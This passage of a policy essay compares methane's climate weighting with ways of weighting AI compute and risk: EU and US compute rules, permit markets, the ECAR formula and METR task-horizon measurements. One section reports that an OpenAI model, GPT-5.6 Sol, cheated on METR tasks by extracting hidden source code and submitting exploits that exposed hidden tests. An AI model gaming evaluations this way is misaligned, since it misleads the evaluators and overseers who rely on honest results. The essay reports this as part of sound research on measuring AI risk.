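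If every gas falls in proportion from its 2019 level, the targets can be converted to account for the change in time horizon alone. The old 40% target for 2030 would have become about 44% on the 100-year count, and the 85% target for 2050 about 86%. Lawmakers left the 2050 target at 85%, so under this assumption the change in horizon weakens it only slightly. The effect could be larger if the state now cuts methane last.

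A target stated only as a CO2-equivalent total can't be converted exactly to new weights, because the total doesn't show which gases the government meant to cut. If methane has a weight of 28, a promise to cut 28 Mt of CO2-equivalent could mean cutting 1 Mt of methane or 28 Mt of CO2. If methane's weight rises to 84, the methane cut would count as 84 Mt, while the CO2 cut would still count as 28 Mt. If a government publishes the tonnes of each gas it plans to emit, anyone can recalculate its target with new weights and see whether the plan has changed.

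## Weights in AI rules and proposals

EU and US rules on AI compute contain weights, because officials had to decide which operations count and whether some count for more than others. Neither set of rules multiplies compute by a factor for danger, but two proposals from 2026 would add explicit factors for risk.

### How the EU counts training compute

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act's wording as of 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers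 who break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

The total depends on which operations a developer includes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from the principle that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts, and then make exceptions:

| Counts in full | Doesn't count |
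| --- | --- |
| Operations that adjust the model's parameters | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Using an AI model to write private training data, including samples the developer throws away | Writing training data that is open to the public |
| Training any models that the developer merges into the new one | Training a "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate |
| | Training the reward models that score its answers |
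| | Failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

In effect, every operation has a weight of 1 or 0. The choice of weight matters most for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger parent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a parent with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 0.1 × 10^25 to generate private training data with it, and trains a small model on that data with 0.6 × 10^25. By the Commission's count, the small model took 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, mainly to close this loophole. The small model's count would then be 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

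Neither answer is obviously right. Excluding the parent ignores where the small model got its abilities, but including it would put ten small models from the same parent over the threshold, even if some of them were weak.

The Commission also counts an operation the same at every stage of training. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Epoch AI points out that an operation spent on reasoning training can add far more capability than one spent on pre-training. A modification that uses well under a third of the original compute could therefore still change a model a great deal.

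Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technology makes that necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April. It says tens of models then looked likely to pass 10^25 within months, but the Commission hadn't committed to an update.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so its threshold should rise as the best models improve. A government that instead wanted to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should lower the threshold, because better algorithms mean that 10^25 operations now produce a more capable model than they did a few years ago.

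### Multiplying chip speed by bit length

American export rules cover the chips instead of the models. Chips can do arithmetic on long numbers, which are more precise, or on short ones, which are faster to process. To compare chips that work at different lengths, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

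TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles this number because each step contains two operations. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Under the 2025 text, exporters need a licence to send a data-centre chip anywhere in the world if its TPP is 4,800 or more. They also need one for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more that have enough performance per square millimetre. A chip below 4,800 is exempt from these limits if its maker doesn't design or market it for data centres, so a gaming chip and a data-centre chip with the same TPP can get different treatment.

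In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on China without changing the formula. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. Officials had previously refused such licenses by default. The chips' memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't measure, must also be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent American laboratory has to confirm each product's figures before export.

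The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so its method gives different results from weighting by bit length. Suppose a cluster of chips can perform 0.6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers in three months, or 1.2 × 10^25 on 8-bit numbers. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and trained for the same three months would cross the EU's threshold. If the EU weighted operations by bit length, both totals would be the same.

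The American formula makes sense for measuring what a chip can do. The EU wants to measure how capable a model has become, so the right weight depends on how much a model learns from an 8-bit operation compared with a 16-bit one. If it learns almost as much from the 8-bit operation, equal weights are better.

An older United States export formula for computers included operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it, partly because including those operations overstated a machine's power for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. Officials at the time were concerned with scientific computing, which needs long numbers. AI training can use shorter ones, so the 2006 formula would miss much of what matters for it.

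### Permits that cost less for safer developers

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article by Joel Christoph, proposes a market in compute permits. Christoph is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who studies the economics of AI governance. Under the plan, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would need permits for their compute and could trade them. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying, and money from permit auctions could pay for testing in poorer countries.

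The risk weight is a multiplier on the number of permits:

permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Independent evaluations would help set the multiplier. A developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits per operation, and a careless one would need more. Christoph suggests no values, so the ones below are invented:

| | Training compute, FLOP | Risk multiplier | Permits needed, FLOP | Cost at $1 million per 10^24 |
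| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | 2 × 10^26 | 0.5 | 1 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| Developer B | 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 | 3 × 10^26 | $300 million |

Developer B could save $200 million by matching A's safeguards, which is a much stronger incentive than a voluntary promise.

But the multiplier also determines how much compute the cap allows. Suppose the cap is 4 × 10^26 permits, just enough for these two runs. If B improves and its multiplier falls to 0.5, the two developers need only half the permits. Other developers with the same multiplier can use the rest to train with another 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so total compute doubles to 8 × 10^26 FLOP. If this compute is half as dangerous per operation, the total risk is the same as before. If its true multiplier is 0.75, the total risk is 50% higher than the cap was meant to allow.

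Christoph doesn't explain how evaluators should turn test results into a multiplier. If developers need permits before they start training, evaluators would also have to judge them by their safeguards and earlier models, because the new model wouldn't exist yet.

He admits that the comparison with carbon has limits. "Compute is not harm," he writes, and he wants permits to be used alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses of AI. He also expects trouble with deciding which runs are high-stakes, with developers who split their work to stay below thresholds, and with governments that might use the monitoring to spy on companies. He argues that imperfect pricing still works better than none. That is plausible if the multipliers are at least in the right order, but a scheme that charged the safer developer more could do worse than no scheme.

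A permit market doesn't need risk weights if it isn't meant to reduce risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market that rewards developers for using compute efficiently, because the cost of computing shuts out universities and small companies and because AI uses more and more energy. For the goal of saving energy, the natural weight on an operation would be the energy it uses.

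### Effective Compute-at-Risk

The most detailed proposal borrows from banking. International rules known as Basel III require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and they measure this by multiplying each asset by a risk weight. In July 2026 Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applied the idea to models that AI companies use internally, which few laws cover. His measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it turned against its developer's intentions:

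ECAR = C × A × R

- C is the model's effective training compute.
- A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that can't act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry.
- R is its reach, the share of users and other systems that it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

A company with a higher score would have to do more testing, commission more independent audits and put tighter limits on what the model can access. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a very capable model with no connection to the outside world would score close to zero. Mehta recognizes that this is too generous and suggests a minimum value of R for any model above a certain capability. He also proposes recalculating the score whenever a model's reach changes.

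Mehta illustrates the formula with a fictional research agent, Model X, which has a C of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85 because the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to software that other systems depend on. The central estimate of its score is 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta would use the top of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the model in the strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10^25 in his example. This gives the company a reason to disclose more, since doing so can lower the score.

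Mehta expects companies to game the scores, as banks have done with risk weights by choosing favourable assumptions. He proposes standard tables for assigning A and R, publishing both the company's own score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties. His numbers are all illustrative, and he hasn't tested the method on a real company. He also takes seriously the criticism that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could give false assurance, because AI has nothing like a balance sheet to audit.

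### Two models that swap places

The numbers in this example are invented, except Mehta's illustrative boundary of 5 × 10^25. Model P has 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute and model Q has 2.8 × 10^26. Both have a reach of 0.25. Mehta describes full autonomy as unrestricted tools, the ability to keep working over long periods and broad network access, but he gives no rule for combining the three. Two assessors agree on the score for each part, but one weights the parts equally and the other gives long-running work half the weight of each of the others.

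| | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Long-running work | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Network access | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Autonomy, first assessor | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ECAR, first assessor | 6.0 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| Autonomy, second assessor | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| ECAR, second assessor | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |

The first assessor thinks P is riskier and the second thinks Q is. They agree on what each model can do but disagree about whether a model that works alone for days is more worrying than one that can reach the internet, so more testing wouldn't settle the question. Standard tables would make every assessor give the same answer, but whoever wrote the tables would have to choose that answer.

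Now suppose P's developer gives it better tools and network access, making it 25% more autonomous than the previous industry leader. P's autonomy is now 1 and its score rises to 12 × 10^25. Q hasn't changed, but its autonomy is measured against the leader's, so the first assessor has to lower it from 0.80 to 0.64. Q's score falls from 5.6 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25, and Q leaves the strictest tier because P became more dangerous.

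Mehta sees this moving scale as a strength because it changes as the industry develops. It suits a regulator who has a fixed number of inspectors and wants to send them to the riskiest models first. But it makes much less sense if the regulator wants to keep risk below a fixed level, because if Q needed strict controls last month, it still needs them.

The moving scale also hides industry-wide progress. If all companies doubled their models' autonomy at the same time, every A would stay the same. Mehta plans to tighten the requirements whenever total ECAR across the industry grows quickly, but that total would not reflect such a change either. He would add results from dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks to detect it. A simpler fix would be to measure autonomy against a fixed reference, such as the leading model of 2026, and let A rise above 1.

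### How much an hour of testing counts

Mehta also weights the hours that experts spend attacking a model to find its weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. He multiplies each hour by the tester's independence from the company and by the access the tester has:

| Access | Weight per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Full access to the model's internals | 1.0 |
| Ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further | 0.7 |
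| Public interface with higher usage limits | 0.4 |
| Ordinary public interface | 0.2 |

He calls these figures "illustrative placeholders". For Model X, the result is:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
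| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

In his example, Model X falls well short of the 1,000 weighted hours it needs. It would fail even if every tester had full access, because the total would be only 720. But if the company's own staff had an independence weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 and the model would pass. A company would therefore gain more from arguing that its staff are more independent than from opening its model to outsiders.

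The access weights matter more for the remaining 412 hours. The government institute could supply them in 412 hours of work with full access, 1,030 with its present access or 2,060 through the ordinary public interface. This gives companies a good reason to let outside testers in. But it also means that five hours at the public interface count the same as one hour with the internals, which seems doubtful for a fault that shows up only inside the model. Mehta's proposal to discount hours that testers spend repeating one another's work would help, but it wouldn't make such a fault visible from outside.

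### Trading training for inference

Developers can also improve a trained model's performance by using more compute each time it answers a question. A common way to use this inference compute is to let the model write out a longer chain of reasoning, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If more inference compute can make up for less training compute, the two have an exchange rate.

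*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated an exchange rate between training and inference compute from published test scores. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match models trained with 10^24 to 10^25, so a tenfold reduction in training compute required roughly ten times more inference.

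The estimate is rough because it rests on one test and little data. Each group also spans a factor of ten, so two models from neighbouring groups could differ in training compute by anything from almost nothing to a hundredfold. The models are much smaller than today's largest. The exchange also has limits. Beyond some point, extra tokens stop helping a weakly trained model, and a strongly trained one gains less and less from further training if its answers stay short.

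Within those limits, the rate would matter a lot for the EU's threshold, which covers compute used before a model's release. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but if it used ten times as many tokens per answer, it might perform as well as one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. Suppose an answer grows from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 and both models have 100 billion parameters, so that producing one token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP.

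1. The developer saves 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in training.
2. Each answer takes an extra 9,000 tokens, or 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP.
3. The saving lasts for 4.5 × 10^25 ÷ 1.8 × 10^15 = 25 billion answers.

A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would use up the saving in less than a month. A small team using a model to find weaknesses in software would probably never get near 25 billion answers, so inference is by far the cheaper way for it to reach the same capability. This is a problem for regulators because a few dangerous uses can matter more than a billion ordinary ones.

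A regulator could try to account for inference by multiplying a model's training compute by a factor, but the factor would differ from user to user, because users choose how long a released model thinks.

### Whether compute is worth weighting

Critics of compute rules think a compute count is a poor guide to danger, whatever the weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* objects that compute ignores how people distribute and use a model. It also notes that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute, and that better algorithms quickly make any threshold out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, adds that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so the danger also depends on how developers assemble these systems and how much compute they use to run them.

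Supporters of compute thresholds reply that compute has practical advantages other measures lack. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute rises with a model's capabilities and risks, that a developer can estimate it before training finishes, and that outsiders can check it. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires a finished model and skilled testers, while a cloud company already knows how many chips a customer has rented. The paper accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. It recommends that regulators use a threshold only to select models for closer examination, and decide on safeguards after seeing the results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes much the same view.

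The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The California report lists the same practical advantages and concludes that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. The EU's threshold already works roughly this way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes 10^25 can argue that it lacks the capabilities that cause concern, and the Commission can add a model that is below the threshold. Either step can correct a mistake made by classifying a model on compute alone.

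Permits and ECAR need more accurate scores than a filter does. A filter only has to put most dangerous models on the right side of one threshold, while a permit price or a safety requirement that grows with the score depends on the size of every score. If Christoph's regulator gives one developer three times the multiplier of another, the first developer's compute should be three times as dangerous, and nobody has yet shown how to measure that.

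Adding weights also gives up some of the precision and ease of checking that made compute attractive. In Mehta's example, the company disclosed Model X's training compute as a single figure, but autonomy and reach are uncertain enough that the final score could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25, nearly a fourfold difference. An outsider can check the compute from chip records but has to rely on somebody's judgement for the other two factors.

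## Which parts of the gas dispute apply to AI weights

A regulator who multiplies AI compute by a risk factor faces most of the choices that climate negotiators faced over methane. Some writers already use climate policy as a guide to AI. Christoph models his permit market on the European Union's carbon market, and *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent a career in climate work, draws lessons for AI safety from the climate movement's mistakes. Neither discusses how to weigh one gas against another, and Mehta uses bank regulation as a model instead. The comparisons in the table, and most of those that follow it, are therefore inferences from the rules and proposals.

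| Choice | Methane | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the weight equalises | Trapped heat, warming at a date, or damage | Operations in the EU, potential damage in Mehta's formula |
| Over what period | 20, 100 or 500 years | Not stated |
| From what baseline | Zero under the GWP, a source's own past under GWP\* | Zero in the EU, the industry leader in Mehta's formula |
| One total or several | One total in most pledges, two targets in New Zealand | One cap in the proposed permit market, separate ratings for each danger at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT |
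| How the number changes | A new IPCC report, then a decision by governments | The Commission can amend its threshold, while Mehta's scale moves with the leader |

The missing time period matters because some effects of AI last much longer than others. A trained model is somewhat like CO2, because once its developer publishes the parameters, people can keep running copies indefinitely and nobody can recall them. The compute that a model uses to answer questions is more like methane, because most of its direct effect ends soon after the machines stop. A total that adds a year of training to a year of answers mixes a lasting stock with a short-lived flow, which is the problem that GWP\* and separate targets were meant to solve for gases. The comparison isn't exact, since a weapon design outlasts the computation that produced it.

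### How placeholder numbers harden

In 1990, IPCC scientists offered time horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion, and seven years later the Kyoto decision used one of them. Some proposed AI figures are also provisional. Mehta calls his weights for testers' access, which range from 1.0 down to 0.2, illustrative placeholders. MIRI's separate proposal for an international treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22, thresholds that MIRI calls its "current best guess".

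Such caveats did not stop officials from adopting the 1990 time horizons, because they needed a number and the IPCC had published only a few. An AI regulator who needs a weight for outside testing in 2027 would also find very few published ones, and might copy Mehta's for the same reason.

AI law already contains round numbers with uncertain origins. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53, California's law on frontier models, sets one at 10^26. A commenter on MIRI's post suspects that lawmakers chose such figures for political feasibility, not safety. That is only a suspicion, and the two laws impose different duties, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain if both thresholds came from careful estimates of danger.

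AI thresholds should be easier to change than methane's weight, at least in Europe, because the European Commission can amend its threshold without the agreement of nearly 200 governments. But the Commission's hesitation over updating the threshold suggests that the power to revise a number isn't enough to ensure that it gets revised.

### Scores that depend on somebody else

A company's score under Mehta's formula depends on its competitors, while a country's GWP\* figure depends on its own past emissions. The nearest parallel to Mehta's formula in the gas dispute is New Zealand's "no additional warming" test, in which the smallest methane cut that would meet the test ranged from 1% to 24%, depending on the rest of the world's emissions.

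Real measurements show how quickly such a score could move. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR calls this the "time horizon", but "task horizon" is a safer name because the measure is unrelated to the time horizon of a gas.

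In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest task horizon of any model, at 320 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If a regulator had defined autonomy as a model's task horizon divided by the longest horizon of any model, Opus 4.5's score would have dropped from 1 to about 0.44 on the day its successor's result appeared, without any change to the model or its users. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.5's new score could have been anywhere from 0.08 to 1.

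Unlike countries, which can't change their past emissions, AI companies can choose when to release a model. Under a relative score, the second-place developer benefits when the leader moves fast, and a leader that holds back a powerful model keeps every competitor's score higher. Neither effect helps a regulator who wants the whole industry to slow down.

### One model, three measurements

Physicists disagree by a few per cent about how strongly methane absorbs heat, but an AI model's measured capability can change by a factor of ten or more depending on the scoring rules.

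In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it submitted work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Task horizon at 50% success | 95% range |
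| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, fossil methane's 20-year GWP is 11 times its 100-year GTP, and those two weights measure different effects over different periods. The treatment of cheating also changes the ranking. METR had estimated 16 hours or more for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Sol ranks below that model under the usual rule and far above it if cheating counts as success.

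METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead judged Sol by other test scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do honest work. As a risk weight, though, it makes a model look less dangerous the more it breaks the rules. Someone worried about a model escaping its controls would want to count a successful exploit against the developer. METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, since Sol did it openly enough for people to catch it. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour.

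How a model compares with others also depends on the success rate chosen, even when the test results are the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's figures for that model at two success rates, both from an older set of tasks than the one behind the 320-minute figure. At 50% success, its task horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded at the time. At 80%, it was 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

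In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the lower threshold, 50% success, is arbitrary and has no bearing on reliable performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% success accurately would need many more, very short tasks, and that broken tasks would distort the results more. Marcus's point is a good one for an employer, but a risk regulator has less reason to insist on reliability, because a criminal who can try a break-in a hundred times may be content with a 5% success rate.

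A change in the tasks also moves the figures. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimates for several models shifted:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| A version of GPT-4 from 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

Opus 4.5's task horizon is 34 times the GPT-4 model's on the old tasks and 89 times on the new ones. METR thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it accepts a slight change in the quantity being estimated in exchange for a better test. The update both corrected the measurement and changed what was measured, a problem climate negotiators would recognise.

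Even with fixed tasks and rules, equal multiples of the time horizon don't mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A weight proportional to the time horizon would rise tenfold in both cases.

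Estimates of AI capability also change when they are based on company data about everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, but the rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. A single number for the model's capability has to average over these differences, so it depends on which jobs people give the model.

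METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A regulator now also has to decide how much judgement counts relative to coding.

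### Three states and a shared bill

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, three states agree to split the $9 billion annual cost of a joint testing institute in proportion to their weighted compute. One state trains large models, mostly for use abroad. Another trains little but runs models for a huge number of users. The third had no AI industry two years ago.

| | Training-heavy state | Deployment-heavy state | Late entrant |
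| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training this year, 10^26 FLOP | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Inference this year, 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Total two years ago, 10^26 FLOP | 70 | 85 | 0 |
| **Bill if only training counts** | $7.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| **Bill if every operation counts equally** | $3.6 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| **Bill if only growth since then counts** | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

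Each state prefers a different method and can defend its choice. The deployment-heavy state would count only training, because other states trained most of the models it runs, and could point out that models acquire dangerous abilities during training. The late entrant would count every operation, because it performs only a tenth of them. The training-heavy state would count growth, and could cite GWP\* as a respectable precedent. If each state paid by its preferred method, together they would raise $3.9 billion of the $9 billion.

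The late entrant would call the growth method grandfathering, and its case is stronger than that of a developing country under GWP\*, because old AI models don't break down as methane does. The training-heavy state might answer that people learn to defend themselves against older models. That is plausible for some dangers, such as known methods of hacking, but the state would need evidence for it, just as climate scientists had evidence of how long methane lasts.

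The other two states disagree about who is responsible, which closely resembles the dispute over methane from exported milk. Better tests wouldn't settle that disagreement, but measurement could help show how much of the danger arises in training and how much in use. If the institute's first reports showed that nearly all serious incidents involved models with many users, the case for counting only training would weaken.

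### Where the comparison breaks down

Scientists who dispute methane's weight all accept the same units, watts per square metre and degrees, and can compute one another's preferred weights from the same inputs. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. A one-point gain on an AI benchmark can reflect a small or a large improvement in ability, whereas a degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer.

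If Lewis is right, tests can rank models but can't supply the sizes that Christoph's multiplier and Mehta's formula need. The gas dispute is therefore less encouraging for AI weights than it first appears, because people argued for more than thirty years even though they largely agreed on the physical measurements.

Much of the evidence on AI is also not public, unlike the evidence on gases. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.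 The company said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but if a permit price depended on such a report, competitors would have to take the report on trust.

AI weights would also go out of date faster than gas weights. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent trend is much faster. At the threefold rate, the value of an operation rises by 30% to 45% in three or four months. Methane's 100-year weight took 26 years to rise by a similar percentage. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in mid-January 2026 that the longest task horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March thought her software forecasts were already much too conservative.

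The IPCC's last two sets of weights came eight years apart, but the first International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review, came out in January 2025 and needed an update the same year. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that models had improved greatly on reasoning tasks, largely without bigger training runs. A weight on training compute would have missed that improvement, however often a regulator revised the weight.

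The risks from separate AI models may also not add the way warming does. The warming from two sources of gas is close to the sum of the warming from each, and physicists know how to make the small corrections needed. Suppose two AI models each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given year when tested alone. A weighted total puts the pair at 20%, however their risks are related. That is nearly right if the two chances are independent, since the chance of at least one disaster is then 19%. If both models share a flaw and an attacker who finds it can use either, the chance stays near 10%. If each model can set off the other's failures, the chance could be well above 20%. A regulator can't tell which case applies by testing the models one at a time.

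### A market, a warning or separate limits

People who take carbon policy as a model for AI mostly care about incentives and urgency. Christoph's main example is the European carbon market, which opened in 2005 with too many permits, and their price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47%. However, the scheme covers mostly CO2, so its participants rarely had to convert amounts of one gas into equivalent amounts of another. Its record therefore supports counting and capping but offers little guidance on risk multipliers.

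An article in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, calls AI "climate change on steroids". It takes the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophic warming justifies strong policy and applies it to AI, adding that the worst dangers could arrive within years instead of decades. This is a reason to act early, but also to distrust precise weights, because if most of the expected harm comes from a rare catastrophe, the right weight depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

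*Notes from the other existential risk* casts more doubt on the comparison. Climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading laboratories and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter. AI might also bring large benefits that few people ever expected from fossil fuels, such as a cure for cancer, which makes restraint harder to argue for. The essay also calls it unfortunate that people came to see the 1.5°C goal as a cliff edge, although the science describes many thresholds at different temperatures. A single compute threshold could similarly lead people to assume that a model just below it is safe.

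The small number of AI laboratories weakens the case for a weighted total. An exchange rate between gases is useful when nobody can examine every farm and power station, so regulators have to rely on a price to bring about the cheapest cuts. A regulator can examine every leading AI laboratory and set conditions for each one. Christoph could reply that a permit price, unlike these conditions, rewards a company for reducing risk more than it is required to.

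MIRI prefers fixed limits on each training run, with no allowance for a developer's safeguards. It argues that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff, where the driver should brake. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is lower than the training compute of several existing models, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. Under a fixed limit, developers can't use better safeguards to justify more compute, much as a separate methane target prevents a country from offsetting CO2 emissions by reducing its herds. The drawback is that a careful developer with a useful project faces the same ban as a reckless one.

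OpenAI already rates different dangers separately. In the safety document for its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company rates both Astra and Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical threats. Astra, but not Sol, also rates "High" for AI self-improvement. Separate ratings let the company match safeguards to each danger without deciding how many "High" ratings equal a "Critical" one.

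A regulator who wanted to rank the two models for a permit price would have to decide how much more a "Critical" rating counts than a "High" one. If "High" is worth 1 point and "Critical" 2, Astra scores 4 and Sol 3, so Astra's score is a third higher. If "Critical" is worth 10, the scores are 12 and 11, which are almost equal. New Zealand had the same difficulty when it combined a separate methane target with an emissions budget for all gases.

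Fixed limits also need updating. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will match today's 4 × 10^24 in about 15 months, so a developer could train the equivalent of DeepSeek-R1 without breaking MIRI's limit. MIRI's agreement would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms and have monitors check larger runs for new methods. Detecting new ideas is much harder for inspectors than counting chips.
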